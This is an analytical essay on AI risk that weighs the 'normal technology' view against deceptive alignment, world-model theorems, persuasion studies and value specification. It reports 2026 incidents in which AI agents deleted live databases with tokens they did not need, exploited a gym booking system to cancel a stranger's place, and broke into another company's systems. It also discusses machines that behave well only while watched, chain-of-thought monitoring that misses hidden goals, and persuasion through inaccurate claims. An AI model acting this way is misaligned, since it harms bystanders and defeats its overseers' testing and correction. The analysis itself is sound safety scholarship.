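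Self-driving cars fit this account well. They took more than two decades to develop, because each improvement let companies test them in only slightly more realistic conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the safer companies did better. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, became the leader. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety, and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. Regulators also helped a little, since every company knew it could lose its licence.

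Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as an example of a technology that escaped these checks. After a car crash, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to trace a harm to the software that chooses what people see in their feeds, and researchers still disagree about its effects. Meanwhile, competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more heavily on such software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. This is a large concession, because their argument only works if people notice a failure and connect it to the machine.

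*AI as Normal Technology* also leaves out military AI, which it says needs a separate analysis, so it does not cover one of the areas where a mistake could do the most damage. A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, points out that the US armed forces already use AI widely, and that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's most advanced model for "all lawful purposes".

According to the same reply, competition can reward companies for releasing flawed models. Even developers who care deeply about safety may hurry, because they think they can prevent a catastrophe only by building a well-aligned superintelligence before anyone else builds a bad one. And some people will build a dangerous machine on purpose. In 2023 an anonymous developer made a bot called ChaosGPT and gave it the mission of destroying humanity. It posted some threats on Twitter and did essentially no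 harm. Since someone has already tried to build such a machine, the argument has to depend on the claim that nobody would give one enough power to do serious harm.

### What a test can catch

Testing is good at catching misunderstanding because a machine that misunderstands people has no reason to hide it. If a machine misreads one request in a hundred, the chance that it gets through 500 test requests without a mistake is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7 per cent. More tests would make that chance smaller.

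More tests may not help with an indifferent machine that understands its testers. A bridge carries its load the same way whether or not inspectors are present, but such a machine has a reason to behave differently while developers are watching closely, because that is when doing harm is most likely to get it retrained or shut down. If it can tell when it is being watched, it can pass 500 tests as easily as five.

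Testing can raise the proportion of indifferent machines among those that people trust. Suppose there are 100 candidate machines. Sixty misread one request in a hundred, 20 understand people and care about them, and 20 understand people but are indifferent to them and behave well only while someone is watching. On average, fewer than one of the 60 will pass the 500 tests, while all of the other 40 will. The tests remove most of the dangerous machines, but the proportion that are indifferent rises from a fifth to about half.

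An indifferent machine can also pass its tests without deceiving anyone, if it never has anything to gain in them from causing harm. A firm that had built ten dams in empty valleys would have a spotless record, but a town couldn't tell from that record whether the firm would protect the town's wells.

Misunderstanding can also get past tests that differ from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but it missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet recognized it. The software didn't hide its failures, so hospitals could count them. LeCun's plan to correct objectives after bad effects appear works for errors like this, but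 it works less well if the machine understands that an effect would lead to a correction and conceals the effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this possibility deceptive alignment, in which a system appears aligned during evaluation or early use but does harm once it has enough power. They acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They argue that testers can examine a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and that progress in AI improves the detection of deception as well as deception itself.

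The evidence on detection is not very reassuring so far. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including some from Anthropic, has found that the chain of thought does not always accurately reflect a model's goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions by lying in their chain of thought.

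The stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's answer works without detecting a system's motives. They want organisations to give each system only the access it needs, stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit, and make its actions reversible wherever possible. Omohundro's chess robot can't rob a bank if it can't reach the bank's computers, even if nobody has noticed that it is seeking money. If organisations use these measures, they protect people both from machines that fail to predict harm and from machines that predict it and act anyway.

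### A deleted database and a gym waiting list

In April 2026 an AI agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, the agent was working in a test environment when its login details failed to match. It decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and nine seconds later the company's live database and the backups on that volume were gone.

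Gadget Review's *‘I Violated Every Principle’* adds that the agent had found an unrelated access token and used it to delete what it assumed was test data. Customers arrived to collect cars and found their reservations gone. The service was down for more than 30 hours, though PC Gamer reports that the incident ended well thanks to help from the hosting company, Railway.

The gym incident happened in Australia and became public in August. A man named Andrew had asked an agent built with OpenClaw to book his fitness classes, and it found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that the agent discovered the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the place of the person at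 the top of the list, then told Andrew he had moved up to third. When Andrew asked it to undo the cancellation, it replied that it couldn't, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and some of Schneier's readers doubted the story. The Australian government's cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), treated it as an example of "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended.

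Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that booking a gym class is exactly the kind of minor job in which they expect bad systems to fail. A start-up's database matters more, but still far less than a power grid. Their argument also implies that a system that fails would be shut down and redesigned immediately, yet companies evidently went on using such agents after the failure at PocketOS. In July the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database that backups only partly restored, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026). In September another Claude agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

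It isn't clear from these reports how often agents fail, and the rate may be very low. But a low rate is hard to detect in testing and still leads to many failures in widespread use. If an agent does something destructive once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem, while a million tasks in ordinary use will produce about 100 incidents. Businesses might reasonably accept this if the agents save them enough work. But the person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list got nothing in return and had no say in whether Andrew used an agent.

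In both incidents the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend were missing. The PocketOS agent could use a token it didn't need, and Railway's system erased the backups together with the data, which greatly amplified the damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. The gym's software let one customer cancel another's place. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look right about which defences matter, but too optimistic about whether organisations will adopt them before they start using agents. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane calling such failures "not only possible but inevitable" as long as AI firms connect agents to live systems without checking that the connections are safe. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, note that laws, courts and public opinion eventually shaped earlier technologies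 too, but usually after significant, preventable damage.

### OpenAI stops and restarts

The best evidence for the view is a pause in training at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

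Fortune reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training or evaluation immediately. This is expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing during development at 20 per cent. LeCun and Pinker would expect a company to spend this money once it had seen its systems misbehave. OpenAI was also acting on models it had not yet released, so the public never had to rely on them.

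OpenAI also said it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical. LeCun expected this kind of correction, although it came only after the break-in.

The July break-in shows a weakness in Pinker's account, in which developers test a machine before giving it power. Developers have to let a capable agent act to find out what it will do, and if the containment fails, the test itself can harm people who never agreed to take part.

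Competition limits how long any company will stop. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Both companies had slowed some releases, but neither was stopping. A developer can fix a known fault during a two-week pause, but searching for faults that a model has reason to hide could take much longer, and nobody can say in advance when the search will be finished.

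OpenAI's new procedures allow up to an hour between detecting worrying activity and pausing it. The agent at PocketOS acted in nine seconds, so what an agent can access matters more than how quickly it can be paused.

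## How much a capable goal-seeker must represent about people

Critics such as Pinker and Brooks hold that a machine could not outwit human institutions without understanding people. Their view includes a more general claim that anything that reliably achieves its goals in a complicated world must know how that world works. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that support the general claim. Whether the knowledge has to include human welfare depends on what the machine is trying to achieve and on how many other things it could achieve if asked.

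### Coping with change takes a causal model

According to *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that some ideal controller follows a fixed rule for responding to each state of the system it controls. The rule could be trivial, such as always doing the same thing, so the theorem does not prove, as people often claim it does, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

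Richens and Everitt prove something closer to the popular version. They consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff, U, which depends on the decision and on the agent's surroundings. A diagram with arrows from causes to effects describes those surroundings. Someone then changes the surroundings, for example by fixing the value of one variable, and tells the agent about the change. The agent must choose well with no chance to practise. A doctor faces this problem after moving to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

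Suppose the agent makes the best decision after every such change and every random mixture of changes. For almost every problem of this kind, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram, with all its probabilities, for every variable that directly or indirectly affects U. The agent must therefore have learned the equivalent of that diagram. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the payoff varies but never its average.

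The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a flood forecaster ought to issue a warning whenever the chance of a flood is above 20 per cent. We don't know the probability, *q*, that the forecaster assigns to a flood this week. But we can announce that engineers will make a flood impossible with probability *p* and will otherwise leave the river alone, which reduces the chance to (1 − *p*) × *q*. If the forecaster stops issuing warnings once *p* passes 0.5, then 0.5 × *q* = 0.2, so *q* must be 0.4. With enough questions like this, we could work out what the forecaster knows about the causes of floods as well as their probability.

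Real agents make mistakes. If the agent's average payoff falls short of the best possible by at most δ, the reconstructed probabilities are wrong by at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. When δ is above zero, the diagram may omit weak causal links.

The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the surroundings, and that the decision doesn't change them. The second assumption fits a forecaster but not a firm that builds a dam. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this assumption, since it mainly simplifies the proofs.

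If they are right, the dam-building firm has to know more about the town than one might think. Suppose dry wells make residents ill, and illness makes them sue. The firm could use the rule that dry wells lead to lawsuits. But if a charity started bringing in clean water by lorry, the residents would stay healthy and nobody would sue, so the rule would lead the firm to give up a profitable dam needlessly. To cope with changes like this, the firm has to represent the illness as well. This is good support for the critics, because much of the human suffering a machine causes is also what makes people respond to it.

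Suppose the falling water table also puts a tasteless mineral into the town's vegetables, which shortens people's lives by a year or two without anyone finding out why. This never affects the firm's earnings, so the theorem doesn't require the firm to know about it. The theorem covers only the causes of an agent's payoff, and some of the effects an agent's actions have on people never influence that payoff.

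### Long plans take a predictive model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose actions change the world. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. *P* is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. People give the agent goals with several steps, such as either repairing a machine in a set order or finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

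Let *n* be the largest number of steps in these goals, and let δ be the agent's failure rate, which means that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two goals it can't both achieve. For example, a robot might have to choose between getting through a sticking door on at least 70 of its next 100 attempts and failing on more than 30 of them. A competent robot chooses whichever is more likely. Varying the required number of successes until its choice changes shows roughly how often the door opens.

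If an agent can achieve goals of 101 steps with a failure rate of 0.1, and an action has an even chance of leading to some state, the error in the recovered probability is at most 0.075. This limit falls as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow for, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

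The result counts against the idea, which Brooks made famous in 1991, that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model. It also supports his later argument that no program could subvert society without understanding how it was harming people. If human society is too unpredictable for a machine to model, nobody can rely on the machine to carry out long plans in it either.

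The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without having learned any of the probabilities.

A complete model can be recovered from the other agents if they are assumed to be competent at every goal of a given length. In the dam's valley, one such goal would be to give every household clean water for the next ten years, and an agent that could do this on request would have to know what dries up wells. The assumption fits fairly well with the AI systems that companies are trying to sell, because customers ask them for help with illness, debt and divorce. It fits less well with a paperclip maximizer. Although some of its many instrumental goals would be about people, it wouldn't need to be good at goals that never lead to more paperclips.

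Even a very general agent could be wrong about rare events. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the formula allows the agent with 101-step goals an error of 0.015, so it could treat the disaster as impossible. The formula guarantees an error of at most 0.001 only if the agent can manage goals of about 22,000 steps.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, but people's experiences are partly hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that an agent sees only in part. However, knowing a hidden fact can't improve the agent's performance if the fact never affects anything the agent observes or has to bring about. Pain that someone conceals and never acts on could be such a fact.

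### What the goal does not need

An agent that plans for only one purpose can use a much smaller model, and may do better with it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when two models are interchangeable for planning. A planner commonly works out the value of a state by adding the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state. In symbols, for a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, the calculation is

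T<sub>π</sub>*v*(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *A*) + γ*v*(*S*′)]

where *s* is the present state, *A* the action that the policy picks, *r* the reward and *S*′ the next state. The function *v* gives the value of each state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this calculation gives the same answer with either model every time.

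For example, an accurate model of the firm's high dam predicts that the wells will almost certainly run dry and gives a one-in-ten chance of a delay. A cruder model gives the same chance of a delay but predicts that the wells will be fine. Only the delay affects the firm's earnings, so the dam is worth 95 to the firm under either model. For a firm that counts only money, the cruder model is just as good and takes less effort to build.

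If the town bought the firm and told it to protect residents' health, the crude model would no longer be adequate. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions can only narrow the set of adequate models, until only the true one is left. For example, with 10 states and 3 actions, it takes 270 independent numbers to describe where each action leads. A planner that has to evaluate every policy with 5 independent value functions could leave up to 150 of those 270 dimensions undetermined, while 10 such functions would determine them all. This fits with the theorem about general agents, which end up with a full model because they have to serve so many goals.

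Leaving things out helps in practice when memory is limited. Grimm and colleagues compared their models with ones built only to predict what would happen next, in tests that included moving around four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. Their models led to better decisions, especially when both kinds had very little capacity. The researchers suggest that the same principle explains the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model to plan with. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that different models represent different parts of the world, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

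### When ignorance costs nothing

The value of a piece of information is the expected score of the best action after learning it, minus the score of the best action without it. Averaging over what one might learn,

value of information = E[max EU(*a*), given what is learned] − max EU(*a*)

Suppose the firm thinks there is an even chance that the high dam will dry out the wells, and it can pay for a survey to find out. If dry wells wouldn't affect the chance of a delay, the high dam is worth 95 and the low dam 80, whatever the survey shows. The survey can't change the firm's choice, so it is worth nothing.

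The answer changes if dry wells would raise the chance of a delay from 10 to 60 per cent. The high dam is then worth 70 if the wells run dry and 95 if they don't, an average of 82.5, so without a survey the firm builds it. With a survey, the firm builds the low dam if the wells would run dry and the high dam otherwise, for an average of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 95 = 87.5. The firm should therefore pay up to 5 for the survey, even though it doesn't care about the wells themselves.

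Even information about lawsuits can be worthless. If dry wells raised the chance of a delay only to 20 per cent, the high dam would be worth 90 in the bad case and still beat the low one, so the firm would lose nothing by being ignorant of both the wells and the lawsuits.

However, a planner can rarely be sure beforehand which facts will matter. If a survey has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 5 and is otherwise worthless, it is still worth buying for less than 0.5. A machine that plans to deal with courts, markets and governments for decades has good reason to learn widely about people, particularly if learning takes few resources. It is most likely to remain ignorant of facts that take a lot of resources to discover and seem irrelevant to its goals.

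### What a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose proxy objective counts only some of the things people value. In a small example of the same kind, a town has ten units of resources to divide between electricity and clean water. People's welfare is √*x* + √*y*, where *x* is the units of electricity and *y* the units of water, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. An even split gives the highest possible welfare, √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. A machine whose objective is √*x* puts all ten units into electricity, which leaves the town with no clean water and lowers welfare to √10 ≈ 3.16.

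The damage may not be visible at first. If the town begins with one unit of electricity and nine of water, its welfare is 1 + 3 = 4. The machine's first four transfers raise this to 4.47, the next four bring it back to 4, and the last one cuts it to 3.16. Anyone who judged the machine by its first four transfers would think it had a good objective.

This machine has to represent how to turn water into electricity, but not what water is worth to people. Having that information wouldn't change its choice, because the last transfer would still add 0.16 to its score.

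Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under quite general conditions, a robot optimizing a proxy drives everything the proxy leaves out to its lowest possible level. They assume that the proxy goes up with each thing it counts and leaves out at least one thing people value, and that having more of anything uses up limited resources. The result holds if the robot's changes to the world eventually settle down.

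In the small example, welfare never falls below 3.16, because the amount of water a person has can't fall below zero. But many things, such as pollution in a river, can keep getting worse for a long time. By the paper's main theorem, optimizing a proxy will eventually push people's welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. Something the proxy leaves out must be able to get bad enough, and every large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable. The second condition means that for every level *u*, the set of feasible states with welfare of at least *u* is compact (closed and bounded). If it fails, there is some proxy that the robot could optimize as far as possible while welfare keeps returning to a fixed level or better.

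One example of the theorem is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, and the designers can include only two of these four in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, optimization eventually does more harm than good.

The proofs don't depend on what the robot knows, so they apply whether it is unaware of the harm it causes or indifferent to it. Knowledge matters more for the remedies. One remedy is to make the robot leave everything outside its objective unchanged, which requires somebody to know what those things are. Another is for people to keep replacing the proxy with one that counts whatever they now care about most. This works in the model if the robot uses resources efficiently, changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and doesn't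 stop them from changing its objective.

Listing everything people value may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on this model and finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even when the agent cares about the same things people do.

### What people notice and can act on

A machine that plans to subvert institutions has to predict how people will react, but their reactions are an unreliable guide to their welfare. People resist a harm only if they notice it, blame the machine for it and think they can do something about it. A town may protest against a harmless radio mast but not notice a tasteless poison in its vegetables. A machine that learned about welfare only by studying its opponents would overestimate the harm from the mast and miss the poison. It would also learn least about people with no power to oppose it, such as babies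 and people not yet born.

The theorems therefore support the critics on large, visible harms, but they allow for a machine that is ignorant of harms that provoke no reaction. How ignorant it could be depends partly on how closely it has to study people to influence them, and experiments on political persuasion give some idea of this.

### Persuasion with little knowledge of the person

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no such conversation.

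Tailoring an AI's arguments to each person, a method of persuasion many people fear, added on average only 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion. The researchers tried three ways of doing this, and none added more than 1 point. They told some models what the person thought about the issue and why, trained others on conversations labelled with facts such as age, gender and party, and used such facts to train a system that picked the most persuasive reply.

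Supplying a lot of information worked much better. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Some approaches that rely more on psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

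The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They also trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's mind, then had chatbots write at least 12 replies at a time and send the one with the highest prediction. For open-source models, this added 2.3 points to the change in opinion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The system chose replies by their predicted effect on people's opinions, regardless of whether those people ended up misinformed.

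Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is good evidence that a machine can learn to predict people's reactions without learning about harm, since the people it misleads don't react to being misled.

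The 2026 experiments also suggest that AI persuades better than people mainly because it writes faster. It beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. But when it was limited to human-length messages written at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The limit cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

These results don't show that a machine can influence people without knowing anything about them. Conversations in the 2025 study lasted seven turns on average, so even a model without a personal profile could respond to what someone said. The models had also learned from human writing what British voters worry about and what a good argument sounds like. The small effect of personalisation shows only that adding a few facts about an individual to this knowledge makes a model slightly more persuasive.

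Changing an opinion in a paid survey is also much easier than subverting a government. In a follow-up five to ten months after the 2026 conversations, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI trying to win over a particular judge or minister would probably gain more from studying that person than these chatbots gained from knowing a participant's age and party.

### Predicting choices without modelling minds

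*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, the best-known attempt at a general model of human choices. The team built Centaur by further training Llama, a language model from Meta, on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The team then tested Centaur on people whose choices it hadn't seen.

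Each model's error score reflects how little probability it gave to the choices people actually made. Centaur scored 0.44 and specialised psychological models scored 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, and the specialised models about 57 per cent. Centaur also did well on some experiments unlike any in its training, including one on logical reasoning.

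Predicting a person's next choice is easier than predicting where a long series of choices will lead. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a task with two options. One gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 rounds the odds switched. People and animals usually notice this after a few rounds and change their choice. When Centaur made all the choices itself, it changed only weakly on average, and in some runs it never did.

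A simple model that always expects people to repeat their last choice will be right in nearly every round if people rarely switch, but it will miss every switch. If it runs on its own predictions, it will repeat the same choice forever. A machine planning a takeover needs to predict changes in people's behavior, such as when a docile public will turn against it.

Binz and colleagues had reported more encouraging results when Centaur made its own choices in another two-option task. Its average score was close to that of human participants, and it explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur, unlike people, doesn't explore more when it has more rounds left to use what it learns. A model can therefore match people's average results without responding to the situation as they would, which makes it less reliable once the situation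 changes.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether predicting choices reveals the mechanisms behind them. Even if these criticisms are right, they might not matter for a machine whose only goal is to predict people. It would have a record of what people choose, but that record may contain little about how those choices affect them.

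### Knowledge that comes with the training

Before its extra training, Llama had never trained on these experiments, yet it scored 0.58 on the same measure, almost as well as the specialised models. Its developers had trained it on a vast amount of text, which apparently already contained much of what psychologists had built into their models.

The value of information explains what a machine would try to find out, but today's language models learn most of what they know about people before anyone gives them a task. This is the strongest reason to doubt that a future machine would be ignorant of obvious human consequences. Medical textbooks describe what contaminated water does to a body, and memoirs describe what it is like to lose a child. A model that learns to predict such text picks up a lot about welfare, whether or not its later goals call for it. Training it for something narrower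 needn't erase this knowledge. After its training on choices, Centaur did as well as Llama on general tests, and sometimes better.

How easily developers can turn a model's knowledge of human values into its goals is a separate question. Human writing mainly covers what people have already experienced and understood, which limits what a model can learn from it about the effects of its actions. If an AI reorganised an economy in a way nobody had tried, there would be no memoirs of living in that economy to learn from. On a card-sorting test outside its extra training, the language model Centaur made far more errors than people do, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

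Very small effects on very large numbers of people are also easy to miss. If a new food additive gave one person in 100,000 a fatal illness, and a billion people ate it, 10,000 would die. The model of an otherwise very capable agent could lack a causal link that weak. Success at five-year plans also does not show that an agent can predict how those plans will affect people after thirty years, especially if the harm comes through several steps, such as a change in diet that affects the next generation.

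A machine that cared about people could miss these effects too, but it would have more reason to look for them. Suppose dry wells had no effect on lawsuits, but the dam-building firm counted the loss of the wells as a harm of 30. With an even chance that the wells would run dry, the high dam would be worth 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 95 = 80, the same as the low one. A survey would let the firm choose the better dam in each case, for an average of 87.5, so the firm would pay up to 7.5 for a survey that is worth nothing to an indifferent firm.

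## Whether an AI that understands human values can easily be given them

Today's language models learn a lot about what people want before anyone gives them a task, so it might seem that developers only need to tell them to do what we mean. Bensinger's 2013 essay quotes a version of this proposal: a superintelligence would have to know that "make paperclips" means "make paperclips without killing anyone", so programmers could make it safe by telling it to make paperclips in the way they mean.

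Bensinger compares building a machine that does what we mean with two other ways to give a machine good goals. Programmers could write human preferences into it themselves, or they could write a general method for discovering preferences and let the machine apply it to people. To build a machine that does what we mean, they would instead write a general method for working out what sentences mean, and then tell the machine "Satisfy my preferences". Bensinger doubts that this is the easiest of the three, even though it needs no theory of what people value. Working out what people mean may involve thousands of separate problems, with no single method that solves them all. Interpreting people's words might also require knowing what they want, in which case starting from language would save no work.

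Language models have undermined these objections. They learned to interpret requests by training on text, without anyone writing a theory of meaning for them. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett quotes Bensinger acknowledging that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language this well before it could match people at science in general. Barnett also found a 2010 exchange in which Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to the suggestion that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If that had been true, AI would have come to understand language too late for anyone to use that understanding in building its goals.

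Another of Bensinger's objections has held up better. A machine that understands an instruction perfectly must still act on it, and it can do so in many ways. Suppose the ministry adds a clause to the dam-building firm's licence requiring the firm to follow every other clause as the ministry meant it. The firm's lawyers will understand the new clause as well as they understood the old ones. But unless the firm already gives some weight to the ministry's intentions, or fears a penalty, it will look for a convenient reading of the new clause too.

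Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger worked, used contraception to make a similar point in a 2017 research agenda. People can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without deciding that contraceptives are abhorrent, because understanding the process that made us doesn't give us its goals.

Still, the proposal would reduce the developers' task to instilling one disposition, to act on what people mean. The machine could work out the rest from what it knows.

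### What Barnett said about GPT-4

People often take Barnett to be arguing that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand human values, and that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, proved MIRI wrong. He opens with a warning that he is not saying this. His argument separates two jobs:

1. Write down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
2. Get an AI to care about maximising that function.

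The first job, value specification, requires something that developers can consult and build into a machine. An AI's understanding of people isn't enough, because the AI might lie about what it knows or stay silent. Barnett argues that GPT-4 comes close to providing a specification. People can describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome is good, and usually get a sensible answer. It also generally does what users intend, even when their literal words would allow something else. Barnett concludes that value specification is easier than MIRI had suggested, and that MIRI's researchers should be somewhat more hopeful about alignment. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that anyone has finished the second job.

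His historical evidence is fairly good. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Soares also drew the two jobs as separate arrows in a diagram and placed the critical work in both.

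Barnett reads Yudkowsky's story about the burning building in the same way. The owner of the Outcome Pump needed a wish that included every judgement they would make about their mother's rescue. The owner is an ordinary person, so a specification as good as an ordinary person's judgement should be enough.

The dam-building firm, whose charter left the managers free to buy votes, illustrates the value of such a specification. Suppose the founders could hire an adviser who judges any plan as a sensible resident would, including a plan to buy votes. They could then write in the charter that the firm must choose the plan the adviser rates highest. This charter would be much better, but it would still depend on the managers following it, and they would now have a reason to mislead the adviser.

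A year later, Barnett said he regretted some careless wording and restated his main point. He recalled that around 2015, many people worried that a general AI would pursue a subtly wrong goal to its logical extreme. He thinks this worry was misguided as applied to current language models, because they usually carry out requests as the user intended. According to a later reviewer of the dispute, people who held the older view knew that a superintelligence could extract human values into a convenient form, but thought it would kill us first.

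### Prediction and preference

In a long reply to Barnett's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would give a thumbs-up. He had always separated prediction from preference, and thought it straightforward in theory to get human values into a machine's predictions but not into its preferences. Human values are complicated, so developers have more to instil, and more can go wrong, than if the values were simple. In a later discussion of the burning-building story, he gave an illustrative figure of 13,333 bits, the information in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

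Yudkowsky compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might use such bearings if anyone could build it, but improving them should not make anyone much more hopeful. The comparison is largely circular. Better bearings don't help with perpetual motion because physics rules it out, but they do help with machines that can be built, such as bicycles. Nobody has shown that instilling human values is impossible, and most children learn many of them.

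Barnett complained that Yudkowsky was answering a stock critic who thinks MIRI expected machines not to understand people. He seems right, since most of the reply concerns whether a superintelligence would understand us, a point on which they agree. But predicting what people value is different from preferring it, and this limits what we can conclude from GPT-4. Barnett's two jobs, specifying human values and giving a machine the right preferences, are separate, and finishing the first helps with the second only if the specification makes those preferences easier to instill.

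### Phoning a stranger

Another participant summarized the disagreement in terms of information, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. According to this summary, if values are complicated, a machine won't come to care about them by chance. But developers may no longer need to transfer all that complexity, because a very short piece of code can tell the machine to call GPT and ask what is good.

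A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short. Nobody thinks that phoning a stranger, or even a moral philosopher, solves part of the alignment problem, so anyone who finds GPT-4 encouraging should explain how to use it for alignment.

This is a fair demand, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. A stranger on the phone knows nothing about the decision, couldn't take in all the relevant facts, and would be far too slow to consult about every step. Other participants pointed out that a language model could be part of the machine that makes the decision and could draw on everything that machine knows. It could then follow the machine's reasoning as it happens.

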